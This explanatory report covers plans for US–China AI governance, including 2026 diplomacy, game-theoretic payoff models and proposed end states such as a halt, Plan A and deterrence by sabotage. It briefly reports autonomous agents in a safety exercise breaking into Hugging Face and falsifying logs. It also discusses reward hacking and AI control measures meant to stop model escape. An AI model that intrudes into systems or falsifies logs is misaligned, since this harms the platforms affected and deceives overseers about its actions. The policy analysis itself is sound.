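# Planning the path to a stable international AI governance regime

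## What planners are trying to reach, and where diplomacy stands

An international AI governance regime would be a lasting set of rules, institutions and checks through which states jointly govern the development of artificial intelligence. States have such regimes for nuclear materials and chemical weapons. As of December 2026 they have none for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, although the United States and China have begun to talk about the risks. Several groups outside government have published plans for moving from the present competition to such a regime, including *A Narrow Path* (2024), *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) and a draft agreement (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. These plans recommend a course without predicting that governments will take it.

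The planners want a stable regime, meaning one that its main parties keep preferring to defection as technology, governments and the balance of power change. That takes more than a signed agreement or personal trust between leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told Xi Jinping at their November meeting in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump must leave office by January 2029.

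A few technical terms recur in every plan. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or, more roughly, in chips. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research. It might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could overcome, which is a large part of why strategists take small leads seriously.

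The Trump administration also uses "superintelligence", or the abbreviation "SI", for advanced AI in general, so a treaty that left the word ambiguous would achieve little. Both senses can appear in one news story. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for AI of every kind, but also quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari's call to ban "artificial superintelligence", by which she can hardly have meant all AI.

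### Why one state's rules may not be enough

If a national law slowed every American AI laboratory at once, none would lose ground to an American rival. They could still lose ground to Chinese laboratories, and no authority above the two states can slow both. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the American version of this worry in an interview, arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese experts by the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sees a paradox in this kind of reasoning, since each side's search for safety in a technological lead can make both less safe.

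A two-party game shows the difficulty precisely. States A and B each choose either to restrain their most advanced AI work or to race. Each cell below gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning, so they both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Appeals to the common good do not solve it, because both states already know that joint restraint would be better for both.

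The table leaves out disaster, however. Say that a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over an advanced system, would cost each state 20 points no matter who caused it. Say also that both governments put its probability at 10% if one state races and 12% if both do. The expected loss is then 2 points with one racer and 2.4 with two, and the payoffs change:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
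| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

Racing against a restrained rival now earns 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so neither state gains by breaking away first. But a state that restrains while the other races gets −2, compared with −1.4 if it races too. Neither state therefore wants to abandon joint restraint or joint racing alone, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability x, restraint is worth 5x − 2 to A and racing is worth 3.4x − 1.4, so A should restrain once x exceeds 37.5%. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, whom aisafetychina also cites, complains that talk of an "AI race" feeds mistrust. One reason to take this complaint seriously is that such talk lowers x.

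Joint restraint requires both governments to fear the danger enough. With these numbers, a government prefers joint restraint to racing alone only if it puts the danger from a lone racer above 5%, the point at which the expected loss outweighs the one point of gain. If B's government puts the danger at 1%, B will race whatever A does. A, however frightened, then does better by racing too, unless a second racer would add more than five percentage points to the danger. In that case a frightened state should hold back even alone, which is the best case for restraint by a single state.

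Verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, can also make honesty the better choice. In the first table, which leaves out disaster, A gets 4 by cheating undetected. If B catches the cheating early enough to resume its own work, both end up with 1. When B does so with probability v, A's expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 3v, and honesty is the better choice once v exceeds one third. That threshold falls to about 16% if both governments put the risk of disaster at 2.5% with one racer and 3% with two. It rises to two thirds for a state that is confident of winning and so values an open race at 2.5 instead of 1.

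Detection is early enough only if it comes before the violator can gain a decisive advantage. Planners call the time between breaking the rules and gaining that advantage "breakout time". An intelligence explosion would shorten breakout time, so the same inspectors with the same instruments would protect the honest party less. Even perfect verification would not by itself bring about an agreement, because states that expect each other to race will still race unless someone arranges for them to stop together.

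The game simplifies, most obviously by treating each country as a single decision-maker and leaving everyone else out. The second omission matters less for compute than it might seem, because the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. These figures come from a United Nations panel and were reported by Reuters in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up despite the gap, and that this complicates any talks. In the game's terms, both states put a high value on the open race, which is when an agreement needs the most verification.

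### What a plan has that a wish lacks

On 23 October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the United States to discuss globally applicable rules so that AI would serve common prosperity and security, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is a policy wish, since it names a good outcome without settling how to get there. A strategic plan also has to explain how to reach the outcome, and that requires a lot of detail even for a modest goal, such as a working alert channel for AI accidents.

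Planners start with the end state they want, such as an arrangement in which two governments each learn within a day of any dangerous AI incident on the other's territory. They then work backwards to the steps that must come before it, a method called backcasting. The order of these steps matters. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and only then could the two agree on a threshold for telling each other.

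Such a path rests on assumptions, which a plan states openly so that critics can challenge them. One unsafe assumption is that companies know what their own systems have done. During a safety exercise this year, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. A failure point is a step or assumption whose failure would defeat the plan, and a serious plan has a response ready for each. In this case the response might be monitoring that does not depend on the company's logs. A fallback plan is the same precaution on a larger scale, for use if the preferred plan becomes unavailable or collapses.

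### The US–China record in 2026

A dialogue between the US and China in May 2024 led later that year to an agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, aisafetychina recounts, but the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after that first dialogue. During Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, but Bessent said he wanted talks on "AI protocols" that would keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, and he thought they could start within four to eight weeks.

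AI came up again on 20 September, when Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for economic and trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI discussion in a single sentence at the end. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the American side proposed at the meeting an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September.

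That visit produced the year's two firmest commitments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announced a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council published almost the same sentences, but with "AI" in place of "SI" and the next exchange "in" rather than "by" November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the two texts side by side. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notice each side would give the other.

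Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

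Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC of an understanding that a person must take part in every military decision AI makes, and that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Reports of the summit also do not make clear whether the dialogue held its November round.

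At the APEC summit on the same day, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

The leaders expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit is an unpromising place for AI diplomacy. Stan reported that the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) had already reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had hollowed out the summit's agenda. The two presidents' business there is mostly about tariffs, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The same officials have so far handled AI diplomacy alongside the trade talks,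 and a breakdown in trade could well halt AI diplomacy too.

### What binds, and what anyone could check

| Commitment | Form | Legal force | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (May, renewed in September) | Separate national announcements | None stated | Whether officials meet |
| Incident channel (September) | Separate national texts, nearly identical | None stated | Whether the line works, but not whether the other side has kept an incident quiet |
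| Exchange of testing practices (10 November) | An American expectation, in a speech | None | Whether documents arrive |
| Humans involved in major military actions (19 November) | Oral, described by Bessent | None stated | Nothing so far |

No published account describes any of these commitments as a treaty or mentions a penalty for breaking one. The military understanding is the most ambitious and the hardest to check, because a foreign government could see little evidence of whether an officer really decided or only approved a machine's recommendation under pressure. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The only measures in the record with the force of law are the American chip controls, which the United States imposed on China.

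More importantly for planners, no commitment limits what either country may build. In terms of the game above, the 2026 diplomacy does not change the reward for racing. It may lead each government to think the other is more likely to answer a call or consider restraint, and McGuire concedes this much when he describes the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure. He also suspects that September's results are close to the most the relationship allows at present.

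The American and Chinese accounts agree on the mechanics but differ on almost everything else. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term super intelligence, while the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* read as neither confirming nor denying his version. On Shenzhen, the accounts differ in substance. Bessent described a rule about military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in which Xi urges the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of the military. The two versions are compatible, but an official in Beijing could follow the Chinese one without knowing about the military rule.

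The United States and China disagree most about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Within days, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and asked for a central UN role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The presidents also differ, at least in public, in how much they fear the technology. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone in Washington, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. If those statements reflect real beliefs, the two sides do not yet share the fear that turned the prisoner's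 dilemma into a more hopeful game.

### The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has taken the slower route of building shared evidence. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts from every region serving three-year terms, first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Its report was to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for member states to discuss approaches, which the UN scheduled for 6–7 July in Geneva. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can oblige a state to do anything.

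The panel's central finding is that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but their chance to act may pass before that evidence is firm. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that proof of danger will bring governments together. The panel also found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and it judged that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Citing the same report, WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, but they are inconsistent and hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

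The panel could matter to a US–China agreement because the second version of the game depends on how likely both governments think disaster is, and a body that both accept could bring those beliefs closer together. The panel has not gone that far yet. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs it, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement gives no probability, so a government inclined to put the danger at 1% can accept it without changing its estimate.

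It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing would accept a number from this panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels keep their authority only while they balance independence from governments with political legitimacy among them. The panel plans to publish its full report in 2027.

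## Choosing the end state

A planner has to choose what limit to set on AI development, which the diplomacy of 2026 left open. That choice determines much of the rest of the plan. If the aim is a halt, inspectors mainly need to know whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. If the aim is slow joint progress, someone must also judge how capable and safe each new model is, and the two governments need a way to decide together when the next one may go ahead. The aim also determines how long an agreement has to last, and a thirty-year agreement must survive at least seven American presidential elections.

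Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040: Plan A*, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that governments cannot regulate or react to AI well until they know what they are aiming for. Planners have proposed six main end states that would restrain AI in more than one country. *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* divides the field differently and includes two aims that need no international regime: dominance, in which a single country wins and then polices the rest, and "immunization", in which societies build defences against AI-enabled attacks faster than attackers can improve. Both matter to planners mainly as alternatives to negotiating.

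### A halt on frontier development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the full text of an agreement to stop frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would forbid every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so these rules would have forbidden it. People could keep using existing models.

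A limit on computation weakens over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. If they tripled that capability every year, a run at the legal limit would after four years match a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as a precedent. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because work on a new algorithm can start on a whiteboard, without the large power draw that can reveal a cluster of chips.

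An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would locate existing chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach fairly small operators. The council's members would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and impose sanctions on those that still refused.

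Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover the whole world because they think a partial one would gain too little time. They estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Their plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips, and that the American and Chinese governments will come to fear superintelligence enough to forgo it for what could be decades. They concede that the political will does not exist today, and that a halt would give up useful AI and the American technological lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

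### Controlled development under a verified agreement

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the US and Chinese governments let frontier AI advance, but slowly enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Semafor. Most of the plan, which the group calls Plan A, covers what happens after a pause of about a year, although Semafor summarised it as US–China cooperation on a temporary pause.

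Plan A forbids large-scale AI work outside data centres that both governments can audit. It also sets a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. Each government would send auditors to the other's data centres, and the two would jointly control the supply of new chips. Other countries would be close to observers and would receive a share of the benefits in return for following the rules.

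These arrangements depend on demanding assumptions. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. It also assumes that developers can control AI that is as capable as the best human experts, and that two rival governments can keep agreeing on when to raise the ceiling.

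*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes the last assumption, objecting that Plan A explains in detail how each government would see the other's computing but includes almost nothing on how they would decide together what to permit. This is a serious problem for controlled development in particular, because it needs a new joint decision every time the ceiling rises, with money and military power at stake each time. A halt needs one very large joint decision and then occasional adjustments.

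AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists the alternatives to Plan A that the group would most like someone to work out in the same detail. They include an indefinite halt (which the group calls Plan S), a joint project, limits on chips, and starting with domestic regulation.

### A joint project, fewer chips, or rules at home first

The joint project is nicknamed "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Its members would develop frontier AI in one place and use regulation to keep all other projects well behind. They would no longer need to race each other, since they would share the results. *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists the conditions for this to work. No uncooperative country can have a large lead, because a country that did would gain little by joining. Progress has to depend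 on very large investments, so that pooling money helps. The project must also move fast enough to stay ahead of outsiders, but not so fast that one member with access to the models could take it over. It is hard to be confident that any speed meets both requirements.

Joint ownership would not make AI itself safe. Scher and colleagues reject joint ownership and several other alternatives, arguing that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. An international laboratory would have more time to work on the problem than competing companies do, but its funders might press it to produce something.

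Limits on the number of AI chips would resemble older arms reduction treaties. Each country would accept a cap on the chips it owns or on the number it adds each year, and inspectors would count chips and watch the factories that make them. Governments could leave the use of permitted chips largely unregulated. The plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing large numbers of chips and that nobody can build a chip factory in secret.

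A compute cap would have to be strict to slow an intelligence explosion much. AI Futures Project estimates that cutting the compute available for AI research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A one-year explosion would then take six years. If the same proportional relationship held for smaller cuts, halving the compute would make the explosion only about 1.7 times slower.

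The best argument for a cap on compute comes from Tom Davidson's criticism of Plan A. He worries about "dry tinder", a growing stock of chips that the rules keep away from dangerous research but that a government could quickly redirect if the rules failed. A cap would leave fewer chips to redirect. AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A with limits on compute would be easier to enforce. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, nevertheless argues that more compute is useful while the two states are cooperating, provided they prepare to control it if the deal breaks down.

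A government could also start alone. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard legal caps on the computation that developers use to train and run AI. Developers would be strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them, while less powerful tools would face lighter rules. National governments would enforce these rules through law and security features in the chips. International agreements would follow for long-term containment.

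A great advantage of domestic rules is that a country can adopt them without other countries' agreement. They can also have effects abroad, since only a handful of companies supply the specialised hardware. But this approach depends on either other countries following or the leading country having time to spare. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, the United States has very little time to spare. AI Futures Project's own domestic-first variant allows for this by moving to an agreement like Plan A if other countries do not regulate too.

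### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduces the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper considers a state whose rival is racing for AI dominance. If the rival loses control of its AI system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to overpower everyone else. The state therefore has a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and the threat of sabotage may be enough to deter the rival.

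MAIM would forbid bids for AI dominance without needing a treaty, because each capable state would enforce the ban itself. Each would spy on rival projects and announce how it would respond to a dangerous one. The response would begin with cyberattacks or disruption of the chip supply and could escalate as far as missile strikes on data centres and their power plants. In a more developed form of the regime, states would deliberately keep their AI facilities vulnerable to each other and might install jointly controlled off-switches.

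An example with invented numbers shows how this could work and how it could fail. Suppose the attacker would lose 10 points from a successful strike, mainly through the risk of war, and 50 points if a rival gained a decisive advantage. The attacker then gains by striking if it thinks the rival's project has more than a 20% chance of success. A rival that knows this will keep its project below that threshold. In practice, neither state knows how much the other would lose or how likely the other thinks the project is to succeed, so one may pass the threshold without realizing it.

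*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, adds the condition that AI projects be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet open enough for rival states to observe the projects and interfere. Large training runs on thousands of chips may meet that condition today, but the agenda warns that this could change. Smaller or more scattered projects would be harder to find and attack.

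The multi-sovereign variant of MAIM adds a new international organisation, which would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. The organisation and every participating state could stop dangerous work. They would use collective off-switches first, and a state would intervene alone only in extreme cases. Supporters hope middle powers such as France and Britain could start the coalition and press larger states to join. They argue that equal access to AI would not by itself end the race, because states would still compete to automate their industries faster and could quickly turn robots and factories to military use.

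Spreading the power to intervene protects against a tyrannical organisation, but it also increases the number of governments that might act by mistake. If each of 20 states had an independent 1% chance of a mistaken intervention in any year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Requiring states to try collective action first would reduce that risk. The variant would also require the United States and China to give up direct control over most of their best chips, which seems a much larger request than accepting inspectors.

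### MIRI's four geopolitical scenarios

MIRI's May 2025 agenda is broader, covering how the world might respond to advanced AI with or without an agreement. It uses four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions.

In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, and later use them to stop frontier development. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested versions of it. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little government intervention. Threat of Sabotage is close to MAIM. The authors rate each scenario for its risk of four kinds of catastrophe.

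| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means a state of affairs, such as a lasting global dictatorship, that becomes practically impossible to change. The National Project is rated high for lock-in risk because a government that wins the race might abuse its position. The government would also have to keep its lead, prevent theft and avoid war while solving alignment in a hurry. Light-Touch fares badly on misuse because companies may release very capable models openly, and the authors doubt that defences against biological weapons can keep up with the weapons.

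*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours the Off Switch partly because building one does not commit anyone to using it. A government that doubts that superintelligence is dangerous might still want to be able to stop AI development in an emergency, or to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. This is a good argument for starting with monitoring and legal powers, but it slightly understates the risks of building the switch. A state that expects its rival to press for a halt as soon as the switch exists may refuse to help build it, and inspections could leak secrets long before anyone uses it.

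The ratings are the team's own judgements. They also cannot settle whether a halt is better than Plan A, which appeared more than a year later, because none of the four scenarios is a verified agreement to continue developing AI slowly. The team lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of its favoured course.

### Halt or controlled development

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that Plan A includes a near-total pause in capability growth around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. Most supporters of a halt would eventually allow superintelligence. Much of the dispute is therefore about where to stop first. *Plan A by AI 2040* is somewhat sympathetic to Plan S, and *Executive summary* quotes its rule for choosing between them. A planner should prefer a halt if the agreement looks stable and more capable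 AI would either add little to safety or be too dangerous, and controlled development if the agreement looks fragile and more capable AI would be both helpful and safe.

Supporters of a halt think alignment is very hard. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights set during training, rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can read off from those weights why the model acted as it did. Developers still cannot stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, or stop models from finding unintended ways to score well. Harder problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance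 of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

Plan A's supporters reply that they do not need to solve alignment before making AI as capable as the best human experts. They rely on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad. Alexander describes guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies would monitor the models and report anything suspicious to people. He accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

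Supporters of a halt answer that dozens of companies would have to apply these methods properly for years. The failures that Scher and colleagues list are good evidence that training does not yet produce reliable goals, but they are weaker evidence against control, which already assumes that goals are unreliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face this year and falsified logs are more worrying for control, although Plan A assumes tighter security, with auditors from both states. An agreement would also reduce the commercial pressure to cut corners, which its supporters can fairly blame for today's mistakes.

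*Introducing Plan A* is pessimistic about how long an agreement can last. It cites the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the plan's authors puts the risk that an AI agreement would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide error bars. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would be about 9%. The agreement would then have a 39% chance of lasting ten years and a 15% chance of lasting twenty, so a halt that needs decades would probably not last long enough.

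The yearly risk may well change. Compliance could become a habit if an agreement survives its early years, and better technology could make cheating easier to catch. Supporters of a halt add that a ban on training new frontier models is a much simpler rule to keep than a moving ceiling. They cite human cloning as a technology that countries have left alone. That precedent is only mildly encouraging, because countries never expected cloning to bring military dominance or double-digit economic growth.

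The two sides also disagree about what situation a failed agreement would leave. If the agreement collapsed after three years, researchers would have had better AI to help them under controlled development than under a halt. But after controlled development, the race would resume closer to superintelligence, and probably with far more chips, so breakout time would be shorter. The halt is the better choice if the extra safety research is worth less than resuming the race further from superintelligence.

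That depends on whether capable AI is needed to solve alignment. Alexander imagines billions of expert-level systems doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much useful safety work is done during it and how much developers can afford to spend on safety. On this view, ten years with today's tools could achieve less than three years with much better ones.

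Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that people could tell good answers about alignment from bad ones. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that humans working with AI on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks modern methods probably cannot produce safe superintelligence, and that people will probably push ahead anyway. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and he can imagine it producing evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt.

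Under Plan A, researchers could test some of the AI systems' work by deliberately building misaligned models under guard and checking whether a proposed method detects them. Such tests are useful, but success on expert-level systems would not prove that a method works on superintelligence. Plan A's supporters say that MIRI's research restrictions would slow ordinary safety work, which often involves experiments on advanced models. The best reply for MIRI is that the restrictions are meant to be narrow and that the Executive Council could relax them once researchers had a convincing case. Some supporters of a halt would instead use the time to improve human intelligence, which would avoid relying on untrustworthy AI but could take much longer.

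The last premise concerns how bad a rival's victory would be. Both camps disagree with supporters of an American national project about this more than they disagree with each other. Both plans give up the American lead. Which country builds superintelligence hardly matters to someone who expects early versions to escape human control, but someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy may see Chinese control as the main danger. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cites critics who say Plan A does not take American hostility to China seriously enough.

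Yet fear of China does not always favour racing, because the worse a Chinese victory would be, the less attractive an uncertain race becomes. Suppose an American official values safe superintelligence at 100 under American control and 0 under Chinese control. The official gives the United States an 80% chance of winning, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% in a race and 10% under an agreement. The race is worth 0.7 × 80, or 56, so the agreement is better if the official values its safe outcome above about 62. If a Chinese victory were worth 50 instead of 0, the race would be worth 63 and the threshold would rise to 70. However, an official who thinks worse of China may also place less value on an outcome shared with it. The threshold also depends on the risks of catastrophe. If they were only 5% and 2%, and a Chinese victory were again worth 0, it would be about 78.

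Governments could start work before settling all this, because both plans require them to find the chips and inspect data centres. But they could not leave the question open for long, because Plan A allows the stock of chips to grow, and they would have more chips to monitor if they called a halt later.

### How the end states compare

No government has tried any of these end states for AI, so the ratings below are rough judgements. The ratings for ease of agreement are perhaps the least certain. A halt is simpler to explain and might appeal to voters who dislike AI. Controlled development lets both countries keep much of the economic benefit, and it offers China a tie in a race it is losing.

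| End state | Safety if kept | Ease of agreement | Ease of verification | Harm if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite halt | High, if the research ban works | Low: both states give up large gains | Medium: training is visible, research much less so | Medium: the race resumes from older models, with less safety research done |
| Controlled development | Medium to high, depending on when governments raise the ceiling | Low to medium: both states benefit but must keep agreeing | Low to medium: inspectors must judge capabilities as well as find chips | High: more chips and more capable AI, partly offset by better safety research |
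| Joint project | Medium: less racing, but one project's mistakes affect everyone | Low: rivals share their most valuable technology | Medium: members see inside, but must police outsiders | High: members may leave with models and expertise |
| Limits on chips | Medium: slows AI without stopping better algorithms | Medium: familiar from arms control, but costly for the leader | Medium to high: inspectors count chips and watch factories | Low to medium: rebuilding the stock takes time |
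| Domestic regulation first | Low to medium until other countries follow | High at first, since it needs no foreign consent | High at home, low abroad | Low to medium: the country may have lost its lead |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Low to medium: depends on accurate threats | High: needs no treaty | Low to medium: depends on spying | Very high: sabotage could lead to war |
| Multi-sovereign variant | Medium to high, if shared control works | Very low: states hand over most frontier compute | High once the chips are in a few places | High: host states could seize the facilities |

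## Working back from the end state to a sequence of steps

Backcasting, or working back from an end state to a step a government could take this year, comes from energy planning. In the 1970s most energy analysts projected future demand and asked how to supply it. The American physicist Amory Lovins instead sketched an energy system he wanted the United States to have by 2025, and worked out which choices would lead there. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in 1982. He distrusted long-range energy forecasts, partly because future demand depended on policies that governments had yet to choose.

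A backcast should show whether the chosen future is possible and what reaching it would require. Someone who gives a global halt on frontier AI a 5% chance can still help plan one, and may find that the early steps are worth taking even if the halt never happens.

### From a list of conditions to a schedule

Planners begin by listing the preconditions for the end state. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI asks whether a proposed treaty would prevent what people are worried about and whether other countries could verify it. Answering these questions adds preconditions to the list. For example, inspectors can check a ban on large training runs only if they know where the chips are, so somebody has to find the chips first.

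The planners then put the list in order, which requires knowing what each step depends on and how long it takes. The example below uses invented lead times. In its end state, the United States and China can each check that the other is not running forbidden training.

| Task | What must come first | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Nothing | 12 |
| Develop an inspection method | Nothing | 24 |
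| Test the method jointly | The method | 6 |
| Negotiate a treaty | Nothing | 18 |
| Pass national laws | The treaty | 9 |
| Start full inspections | The chips, a tested method and the laws | 3 |

Finding the chips and then starting inspections takes 15 months. Completing the treaty and the laws and then starting inspections takes 30 months. The longest chain, which engineers call the critical path, is developing the method, testing it and then starting inspections. It takes 33 months, so the governments cannot finish sooner, however fast their diplomats work.

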